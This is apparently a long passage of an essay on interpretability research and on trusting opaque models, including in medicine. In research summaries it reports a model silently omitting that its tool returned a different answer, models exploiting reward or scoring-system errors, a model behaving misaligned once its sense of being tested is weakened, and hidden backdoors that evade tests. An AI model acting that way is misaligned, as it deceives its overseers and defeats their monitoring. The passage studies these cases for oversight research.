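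Some recent work has returned to single neurons. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and the audits count these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. The researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

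Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and better-designed networks. In the old image classifier InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a redesigned version with the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata, who watched neurons develop during training, regards such cases as a single job that grew, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the detections unrelated. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations the researchers include, and Cammarata presents the whole account as a working hypothesis.

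Researchers have some ways to check descriptions of what neurons do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions by using them to predict when neurons fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the model's output, and test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In one of their examples, the same neuron adds "John" when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. This effect is easy to describe, but it doesn't show which subject activated the neuron.

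Researchers can label most of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain most of its behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If researchers understand 97% of neurons and an answer depends on 50 picked at random, the chance that they understand all 50 is only about 22%. Even then, they would have to work out how the 50 combine.

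### Circuits

Researchers study such combinations by tracing *circuits*, groups of neurons, features or attention heads that together produce a certain behaviour. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes one procedure for GPT-2. It replaces each part of the model with a transcoder, which learns to imitate that part using only a few active features at a time. For example, the transcoders use about 10–20 features per word to imitate the calculation that determines which words an attention head reads from. The procedure then finds the features that produce the chosen behaviour. The resulting circuit is in the transcoders, so researchers still have to check that it describes the original model, for instance by switching off the corresponding parts.

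In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491. They asked it to use a tool that runs code, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number.

To find out why, the researchers built an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the problem, so it had apparently computed the answer before calling the tool. Its reply drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the former.

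The graph supports an explanation that the team had already reached by translating activations into text. Agreement between the two methods is useful evidence, but a gradient measures only the effect of a small change, so it may not accurately predict what would happen if a feature were removed. A more direct test would be to switch off the "91" features and see whether the model outputs 492.

Researchers cannot easily quantify what this explanation leaves out. It accounts for the choice of 491 over 492, but not for how the model calculated 491, and it covers only a single answer. In a network as small as those in AlgZoo, researchers can at least count the neurons they have not explained.

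### Translating activations into text

The main method in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, the *natural language autoencoder*, converts an activation directly into English. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the *reconstructor* estimates the original activation from this text alone. The researchers first train both on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. They then train the pair together to make the estimates more accurate.

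They measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the estimates) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the estimates give an error of 3, the share of variance explained is 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8, so they missed 20–40% of the variance. A small variation in an activation may decide the answer while a large one makes no difference, so this percentage doesn't measure how much of the model's reasoning the text left out.

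To check whether the text described something the model used, the researchers had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted a few related words and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

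Another experiment avoids the concern that any text containing "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write that word. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the text, so that even numbers earned a penalty. Adding the resulting difference to the activation made odd answers much more common.

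There was little sign that the autoencoder had developed a code that the reconstructor could use but people could not see. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French only slightly reduced the share of variance explained.

The verbalizer's text often contains false statements. For example, when the model was processing a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring words. The researchers could check these statements against the passage, but they had no such check for statements about what the model suspected or intended.

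Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the autoencoders' measure of success is the wrong test of faithfulness, because a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, "the man with the martini" may lead you to the right person at a party even if he is drinking water.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results partly support this objection. Deleting a single true claim from the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, so some false claims apparently helped to identify the activation. The editing experiments are better evidence of faithfulness than the reconstruction score, because they show that changing what the text says can change what the model does in a matching way. However, they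 support only the statements that someone has edited and tested.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. An overseer may need a broader standard, since a claim can be true of an activation that has no effect on the model's answer.

It is unclear whether more training makes the false statements more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased, even as the text became more useful for predicting what the model would do. The two studies used different models.

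Chen attributes part of the problem to the training target, a single best guess at the activation. Suppose one text fits activations of −1 and 1 equally well, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, with equal probability. For both texts, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they produce the same training signal. Chen instead models the whole range of activations that fit a text, which kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

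*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activation to reconstruct the passage the model was reading, then has a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points better. People can compare the reconstruction with the real passage, which makes errors easier to catch. The method shows what information the model kept from its input, but an overseer often needs to know what the model did with that information.

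### Labour and scale

Some of these limits are practical. A model with a million neurons has two million poles. If each had a ten-word description, reading them all at 250 words per minute would take about 33 working weeks. AI agents can write the descriptions, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, so this amount of work is now possible. But a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and a list of descriptions doesn't show which pairs matter for a given answer.

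Translating a model's activations into text can produce far more text than the conversation being inspected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allow just under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so translating one layer's activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation could produce almost five million tokens. Translating only a sample reduces the output but can miss things. In one safety test, the researchers translated activations at 50 random tokens from each long response. The model's suspicion that it was being tested showed up less often in these translations than in the responses themselves.

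The choice of layer also affects what an inspection reveals. The researchers studied a model with a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Text from a layer just before the middle mentioned these errors as a general phenomenon. Text from a later layer often mentioned the model's individual biases but did not connect them to the scoring system.

Some processing may also be hard to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that language models have a limited set of internal representations that they can report and use flexibly in reasoning. Much more of their processing is automatic. A tool that finds the concepts a model is ready to express would leave most of this automatic processing unexplained.

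### Several explanations for the same network

More effort would not settle every question, because several explanations can fit the same evidence. In statistical terms, explanations of networks are often not *identifiable*, meaning that the available evidence could not determine them uniquely.

Suppose a dictionary of features has the direction (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "square". It describes the activation (1, 1) as red plus square. A larger dictionary might also contain (1, 1) as a single feature, "red square". Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly. The description with one feature is shorter, but that doesn't show that the network treats red squares as a special category. To find out, researchers would have to look at how later layers use the activation. If those layers respond to redness in the same way whatever the shape, the description with two features is better.

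Circuits can also be ambiguous because of redundancy. Suppose an output turns on if either of two neurons is active, and both are. Either neuron is enough by itself, so there are two equally small circuits. If researchers switch off one neuron at a time, the output stays on, which could lead them to conclude that neither neuron matters.

A wrong interpretation of a network can last a long time. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they were wrong, because no later neuron reads that combination. The evidence against their interpretation had been in the weights all along.

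Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes a more general objection. Many interpretation methods assume that units and weights stand for particular things in the world, and Duede thinks the evidence doesn't justify this. He compares deep learning models to the lattice gas, a simple model of flowing liquid in which points move around a grid in discrete steps. The lattice gas can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that real water has a grid.

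The newer studies of neurons weaken this objection but don't remove it. They provide evidence that many neurons have a describable role inside the model, such as adding the word "John", but Duede asks whether the parts of a model correspond to parts of what it represents. A neuron in a medical network might have a clear effect on the diagnosis and still not correspond to anything in the patient's body.

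### Different rules on new inputs

Models trained on the same task can also follow different rules that become visible only on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

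| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule | Kind of string seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Valid | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| (())) | Invalid | Invalid | Valid | Yes |
|)( | Valid | Invalid | Valid | No |
| )(() | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | No |

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test strings. On strings where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. The rule a model followed depended on its number of layers, whether training penalised large weights, and the random seed.

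A few models with a single layer accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it would accept half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kinds of input they had seen. Testing such a model on ordinary strings, however many, would not have revealed the rule.

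Simple inspection helped to predict what the models would do. Using only ordinary strings, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point from all other positions. In the string `())(`, only the third position meets this condition. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, and adding attention patterns to the training settings improved the predictions.

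The heads did not necessarily carry out the rule they predicted. When Li and colleagues switched heads off, they found that some types that predicted the nesting rule had been suppressing it. A second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but switching off the heads did not change its behaviour on new sentences.

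A sign can therefore predict a behaviour without faithfully explaining it. An evaluator who only needs a warning might accept such a sign, but an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour needs its cause. Even a cause found on ordinary inputs may be a poor guide to new ones, because the effect of switching off an attention head on ordinary strings was only weakly related to its effect on new strings.

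The study by Li and colleagues is a proof of concept and would be difficult to repeat with a large commercial model. They had hundreds of models to compare and knew in advance which two rules to expect. An evaluator usually has one model and may not have thought of the rule it will follow.

### Searches with no known shortcut

Even for researchers with full access to a model and the patience to read all of it, finding the best explanation can require too much computation. The small Pythia models have 144 attention heads, which can form about 481 million groups of five. Checking every group of every size would take about 2 × 10⁴³ tests. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, which may miss the smallest circuit.

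A toy network shows why there may be no good shortcut for finding the smallest circuit. It has three detectors, all active, and six checks. A check passes if at least one detector connected to it is active, and the output comes on only if all six checks pass. Detector A is connected to checks 1, 2 and 3, detector B to checks 4, 5 and 6, and detector C to checks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The smallest circuit that keeps the output on is A and B. But a search that always adds the detector covering the most remaining checks would start with C, then need A for check 3 and B for check 6, and so include all three.

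The smallest circuit is easy to find among three detectors, but finding it among thousands is the "set cover" problem, which is NP-hard. A method that solves every case in a reasonable number of steps exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question. Checking that a network never gives a certain output on any input is also NP-hard, because a network can encode a logic puzzle and give that output only when the input solves it.

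Unless P equals NP, these results rule out a fast method that always finds the shortest explanation. But they concern the hardest cases, and the networks people actually train may be easier. An overseer may also be satisfied with a circuit that is slightly larger than necessary.

Networks deliberately made hard to inspect are a greater worry. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide behaviour in some kinds of model so that no efficient test will find it.

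### Full understanding or useful tools

The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about understanding their models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus away from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Full understanding has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on text translation and similar tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

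The change is partly due to urgency. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, which may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A tool that detects some unwritten plans this year could be more useful than a complete theory finished after the models have been replaced.

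Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but the rate of such behaviour rose to roughly 8% when researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested. They needed to understand only one direction in the model's activations to discover that the test result was misleading.

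Full understanding of a model is most worth seeking when an overseer has to rule something out. A tool that gives only partial understanding can show that a model has a dangerous tendency, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it has none. The models that classified new strings by their first bracket had passed every ordinary test. A search for the two expected rules would not have revealed this third one, but a full account of the models' computation would have.

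Cammarata's results also suggest that researchers may have given up too early. If older networks looked tangled largely because of poor design and weak tools, the main reason for thinking full understanding impossible is now much weaker. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. This claim about the models' parts is encouraging, but nobody has yet turned such a list of parts into a complete account of a large model's behaviour.

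Overseers of large models currently have to work with partial tools, and they still need research into mechanisms because those tools depend on it. The text explanation of the 491 answer became more credible when an attribution graph supported it, and researchers have also compared such explanations with features from sparse autoencoders. Without this kind of independent evidence, a monitor that produces fluent English could be wrong for a long time before anyone noticed.

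## Whether an overseer needs an explanation

Doctors use MRI scanners without being able to fully explain how they work, and few people worry about this, because the scanners work. An overseer could take the same attitude to a neural network. If it gives the right answer often enough, it may not matter that nobody can explain how. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people generally already think about machine learning this way, if only implicitly. If this attitude is right, the limits of today's inspection tools are less of a problem than they seem.

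### Trusting a process that usually works

Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this attitude with a philosophical position they call *computational reliabilism*. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine may have been luck. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is likewise justified in believing a computer simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

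Durán and Formanek next argue that researchers can establish this without following the simulation's steps. Researchers can check whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its results match measurements, and whether differently built models agree. For example, Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one with individual people and their contacts, the other with regional populations that mixed more evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional one put the share of people affected 5–10% higher. Durán and Formanek also count as evidence the track record of the techniques used to build the simulation, and expert judgement, which they consider weak by itself.

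If both premises hold, nobody needs an account of the system's inner workings. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, draw this conclusion for medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose that none of them can explain.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem, because a program that shows which parts of a scan mattered to a network may itself be opaque and need explaining. This is a fair warning about interpretability tools, but tests of reliability have the same difficulty, since somebody has to show that the test data are sound. Durán and Formanek accept that each method of checking must itself be reliable, and they leave open where this chain of checks ends. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not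 sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

Under Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer doesn't know that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to be able to give reasons for the methods of checking they rely on. Overseers need this stricter standard because they answer for what they approve. Patients and loan applicants can't be expected to do the checking. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assigns it to developers and the authorities that use their models, because it takes statistical expertise.

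### Reliable for which cases

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and applies it to a notorious network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954, which is the chance that it rates a random photo of a criminal above a random photo of someone else. Guessing would score 0.5. Durán treats the score as about 95% accuracy, which is not quite the same. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and trained again, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had not simply memorised the photographs.

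Durán still considers the network unreliable, because whether somebody is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing connects the network's facial measurements with either. Durán therefore counts technical performance as only one of three kinds of evidence for reliability. The others are a sound basis in the relevant science and acceptance by communities that have debated and tested the results.

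The verdict is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition, under which an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. A network that was right about 95% of new faces would meet that definition, whatever its scientific basis. The better objection is that a score on these photographs is weak evidence of how well the network would work on other people. Around 40% of the photographs showed criminals. Suppose the police used the network in a town of 10,000 people where 1% are criminals, and it was right about 95% of each group. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals.

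Looking inside a model can help determine where it is reliable. The network that supposedly recognised sexual orientation was meant to use the structure of the face, but Sullivan reports that saliency maps showed it relying heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle. This reliance, which an accuracy score would not have revealed, suggests that the network could fail on people photographed without makeup. Even a partial explanation can therefore be evidence about reliability, if it is accurate enough.

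A system can also be reliable in one setting and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, although Durán notes that many of the claims made for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors, though a match doesn't guarantee that a recommendation is right. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that it makes no sense to judge such a system on every possible input, because an AI system can be dependable over a substantial range and very unreliable outside it. An overseer then has to know whether a given case falls within that range, and the model's output may not show this.

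### When a doctor and a model disagree

When a specialist and a model recommend different treatments, she can't ask the model for its reasons as she could ask a colleague. Joshua Hatherley, in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this the *reconciliation problem*, the question of how far users should change their own judgement because of an output they cannot question. According to computational reliabilism, users should defer to whichever is more reliable, the model or themselves.

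Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no diagnostic question correctly for 90 patients in 100, and a doctor does so for 85. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree about 15 patients, the model is right in 10 of those cases and the doctor in 5. The doctor would be right more often if she always deferred to the model than if she never did, but she would give up five correct diagnoses where the model was wrong. An explanation would be useful if it helped her recognise those five cases.

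Hatherley objects that nobody may know whether the model or the doctor is more reliable. In 2025, he thought that models had rarely been shown to outperform doctors and that critics had usually found those demonstrations exaggerated. That judgement may soon be out of date. His point that the answer can differ between the whole population, one hospital and one group of patients will last longer.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a pacemaker. The model is correct for 94% of the patients without one but only 60% of those with one. The doctor is correct for 85% and 80%, respectively.

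| Who decides | No pacemaker (900) | Pacemaker (100) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, always | 765 | 80 | 845 |
| Model, always | 846 | 60 | 906 |
| Doctor for pacemakers, model for the rest | 846 | 80 | 926 |

Separate results for each group are enough to find the best rule here, without an explanation of the model. But a patient with a pacemaker may also be over 80 and have a rare blood type, and each further division leaves fewer cases to learn from. If the model is right about 12 of the 20 patients in a group and the doctor is right about 16, the difference could easily be due to chance. Test results therefore become unreliable for the narrow groups that most resemble the doctor's patient, which are the groups she most wants to know about.

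An explanation might help at that point. If the doctor could see that the model had reacted to the pacemaker's shadow, she could reasonably ignore the model's output. However, Hatherley cites experiments in which explanation tools produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks, and others in which adding an explanation made decisions worse. A doctor who receives an unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who receives only the group's error rate.

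Reliabilists do not have to recommend following every output. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats reliability as a defeasible reason to use an output, meaning that other information can outweigh it. It also proposes counting the performance of people and AI working together as evidence of reliability. This fits the example, where the mixed rule beats both the doctor and the model.

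Durán and Jongsma themselves think that justified belief is not enough for action. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. For safety's sake, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and still disagree about how to weigh the risk of infection against the side effects. Knowing how the algorithm arrived at its prediction would not settle that disagreement.

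### What a mistake would cost

Sullivan's view that greater harm calls for more transparency comes from the idea of *inductive risk*. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis may be wrong, so the evidence they demand should depend on how bad the mistake would be. Sullivan thinks that when the social stakes are high, researchers should use a dependable method to check what a model relies on, even if it needs far more computing than a rough one. A model that reads handwritten digits does not call for the same effort.

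She limits this to using models to explain and understand the world. She discusses deploying them only in a footnote, where she says that high stakes might sometimes *lessen* the need for transparency and refers to Durán and Formanek. One such case would be an alarm for heart failure that is almost always right, since the patient could die while a nurse waits for an explanation.

For deployment, the argument needs another basis, and one is the number of tests it takes to show that an error is rare. If a model makes a certain error once in N cases, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent tests is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3N. To be fairly confident that an error happens less than once in 100 cases, an evaluator needs about 300 tests without one. For less than once in a million, the evaluator needs about three million. The tests must also be similar to the cases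 the model will handle in use. If a single error would be catastrophic, testing may never provide enough evidence, and the evaluator has to look for evidence in the model's workings or limit what the model is allowed to do. An explanation used in this way would have to be extremely faithful, since the computation it leaves out could contain the error.

Sometimes people can avoid the question by checking the output. Duede distinguishes between using a network's output as a finding and using it as a hint. In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were related to an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, so a relationship probably existed. They then measured how strongly each geometric quantity affected the network's performance,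 which led them to three quantities that they used to formulate a conjecture. Mathematicians accept such a conjecture only if it is proved, so the network's opacity does not matter.

A doctor can similarly order a biopsy after a network flags a scan. This works only if the biopsy is affordable and its result arrives in time. It also catches false alarms more easily than tumours the network missed, because doctors don't order biopsies for scans that look clear.

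### Models that change after approval

Medicine also accepts drugs largely on the basis of trials, and Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* examines the suggestion that machine learning should adopt similar standards. One obstacle is that the molecule in a pill stays the same after its trial, while developers often change a model after release. They have good reason to, because a model's performance can drop when the data differ from its training data. This can happen when a hospital replaces its records software, when wealthier patients move into the area, or when a celebrity's diagnosis sends many healthier people to be tested for a rare disease.

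Hatherley describes two situations that updating a model can create. In one, a doctor enters a patient's details and accepts the model's diagnosis. The developer then updates the model, and it gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who is the same in every relevant respect. In the other, a doctor works at two hospitals that started with the same model but have each updated their copy on their own patients. Two equivalent patients receive different diagnoses on the same day. The copies could diverge even if the hospitals trained them on identical data, if they used the data in a different order.

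Hatherley calls the resulting problem *update opacity*. It occurs when experts cannot tell, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives output y for input x when an earlier version gave z. He classifies it as a subtype of inference opacity. Update opacity does seem to imply inference opacity, since experts who could explain both outputs could explain the difference. But a model can be inference-opaque without being update-opaque. Suppose a network gives each patient a risk score, and an update only lowers the threshold for treatment from 0.5 to 0.4. Experts may not know why a patient scored 0.45, but they can see that the recommendation changed because the threshold dropped.

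His definition also leaves out the question of what in the new data caused the change, which users are likely to ask. A complete comparison of the two versions' computations would not answer that question, because it is about training.

Updates complicate computational reliabilism because much of the evidence that a model is reliable comes from the old version. A clinic with 40 patients a day needs 75 days to collect the 3,000 cases that would show an error rate below one in 1,000. If the model changes every week, the clinic never collects enough cases for any one version. Testing each version on stored records is faster, but the developer is updating the model because new patients differ from the old ones in those records.

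A reliabilist could reply that an overseer should judge the whole updating procedure, including its tests, rather than any single version. Fifty successful updates would then be a reason to trust the fifty-first. This is sensible and resembles how people trust an airline's maintenance department. But it also raises an old problem for reliabilism, which epistemologists call the generality problem. The same output comes from this version, this product line and this company's way of working, and each may have a different record.

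### A better model and a worse team

A doctor and a model can perform worse together even when the model improves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) gave early evidence of this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They found that an update could make a system more accurate and still lower the performance of the person and system together. Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and on three high-stakes classification tasks, standard training methods did not produce updates compatible with what users had learned.

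For example, suppose a doctor has learned that her model is always right about patients under 60 and often wrong about older ones, so she accepts its answers for the younger group and diagnoses the older patients herself. The developer then updates the model, but she keeps dividing her patients the same way.

| Correct diagnoses | Under 60 (70 patients) | 60 and over (30 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
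| Old model alone | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| New model alone | 62 | 28 | 90 |
| Doctor with old model | 70 | 27 | 97 |
| Doctor with new model | 62 | 27 | 89 |

The model gains ten correct diagnoses, but the team loses eight. The old model made more mistakes, but the doctor could tell which age group they would fall in. Hatherley reports that teams eventually recover as users adjust, although patients may come to harm in the meantime. In this example the team would not recover fully. If the doctor is right about 90% of patients of any age, the best she can do by choosing who decides for each age group is 63 + 28, or 91.

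Three years of accuracy figures for the model alone would not show any of this. The results fit the reliabilist's general approach, provided that the team is what is tested.

### Ways to make an update easier to follow

One remedy that Hatherley considers is the *bi-factual explanation*, an account of why one thing happened in one real case and something else happened in another. Such an explanation is easy to give for a weighted sum. Suppose a model recommends treatment above a score of 2.8. The old version adds 2 points for fever and 1 for age over 60, while the new version adds 1 for fever and 1.5 for age. The score of a patient over 60 with a fever falls from 3 to 2.5, so the model no longer recommends treatment. The new fever weight lowers the score by 1 and the new age weight raises it by 0.5, which fully explains the difference.

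In a nonlinear network, the contributions do not separate like this, and Hatherley expects explanation tools to offer plausible stories about a change instead of the actual reasons. Comparing two approximate explanations can compound their errors. If each gives the doctor an estimate of how much the fever counted, with an error of up to 5 points, an apparent change of 4 points may not be real.

More recent experiments compare the internals of different versions of a model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, and Nief and colleagues did it by switching on a LoRA addition for a single word. The second comparison is especially direct because a LoRA addition is the difference between two versions. Both teams changed a model and watched its behaviour change, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible but untested explanation.

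Such comparisons may be easier than explaining either version from scratch. An update that starts from the old weights probably keeps most of the old internal coordinates, whereas McCann had to rotate the coordinates of separately trained models to align them. But both teams were investigating a large change in behaviour that they already knew about. A doctor wants to know why the answer changed for one patient. That change may have come from many small changes in the model, and neither experiment shows that researchers can explain it to her.

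Hatherley's second proposal is *dynamic model reporting*. With each update, the developer issues a card that lists new performance figures, changes in the training data and newly discovered weaknesses. Hatherley doubts that this would help much, since a card describes the model in general and not the case at hand, and daily updates would produce more cards than anyone could read. He may be too pessimistic. A card listing a drop in accuracy for patients under 60 would have warned the doctor in the example about the habit she needed to change, although it would not have shown her which of those patients the model was now getting wrong.

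The remaining option is to constrain the update itself. Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score*: of the cases the old version got right, the share that the new version also gets right. The new model in the example scores 72 out of 80, or 0.9, if it keeps all ten of the old model's correct diagnoses of older patients. To raise the score, developers can train on

ordinary loss + λ · (loss on examples the old version got right)

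so that new mistakes cost more than old ones. A larger λ makes the update more compatible but tends to make it less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users to improve this trade-off, with gains that varied widely from user to user.

Compatibility protects what users have learned without requiring an explanation. But it requires known right answers, and Hatherley points out that doctors have no agreed test for some conditions, such as sepsis. It also does not detect changes that leave the answers the same. In the Pythia run that He and colleagues followed, for example, the model came to rely much less on a single attention head while its accuracy stayed high. Two checkpoints from that run could be highly compatible on familiar sentences and still differ on unfamiliar ones.

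Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until better remedies exist. That depends on how much less accurate they are, which he rightly calls an empirical matter. An easier precaution is to keep the old version and run it alongside the new one for a while. The hospital could then send a doctor every case on which the two disagree, without needing to know why.

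### Whether people are any less opaque

Søgaard thinks the debate holds networks to an unfair standard. Opacity matters in practice only if something more transparent is available, and the usual alternative to a model is a person. Mary, the doctor who linked her patient Eric's bushy eyebrows with sleep apnea, is opaque in both of Søgaard's senses. A brain scanner that recorded every signal would leave investigators with billions of events to interpret, much like a network's printout. To find out how she learned to make that link, they would need a recording of her brain and surroundings throughout her life, whereas a network's developer could have kept a log of its training.

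Søgaard's comparison shows that a complete account of a model's computation is too much to ask, since doctors have never given one of their own reasoning. But it doesn't show that a model and a doctor with the same error rate deserve the same trust.

In answering a similar objection about updates, Hatherley stresses that people can say why they have changed their minds, though he concedes that they don't always do so. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the rules on protective equipment for hospital staff changed often and without clear reasons, and many doctors lost confidence in the rules. His contrast between people and machine learning systems also fits a diagnostic classifier better than a language model, which will answer questions about its output. But a fluent answer is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its tool had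 returned 492, it didn't mention the discrepancy.

People's accounts of themselves can be just as wrong, so the value of questioning Mary can't depend only on her first answer being true. The health authorities can also put other cases to her, compare her reasons with her records and hold her to those reasons next time. But a network is easier to investigate when the question is whether one detail affected a decision. Engineers can edit the eyebrows in Eric's photograph, run the same version again with everything else unchanged, and repeat this for a thousand other patients. They can't run the same test on Mary, because she has already met Eric.

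A widely used model also needs stronger evidence than any single doctor does, because its mistakes affect more patients. Mary's habit affects only her own patients, and Eric can go to another doctor. If two doctors each make a mistake in 10% of cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong about 1% of patients. If both follow the same model, and it is wrong in 10% of cases, both will be wrong about 10% of patients, and a second opinion adds nothing. Real doctors share some of their training and their mistakes, which reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

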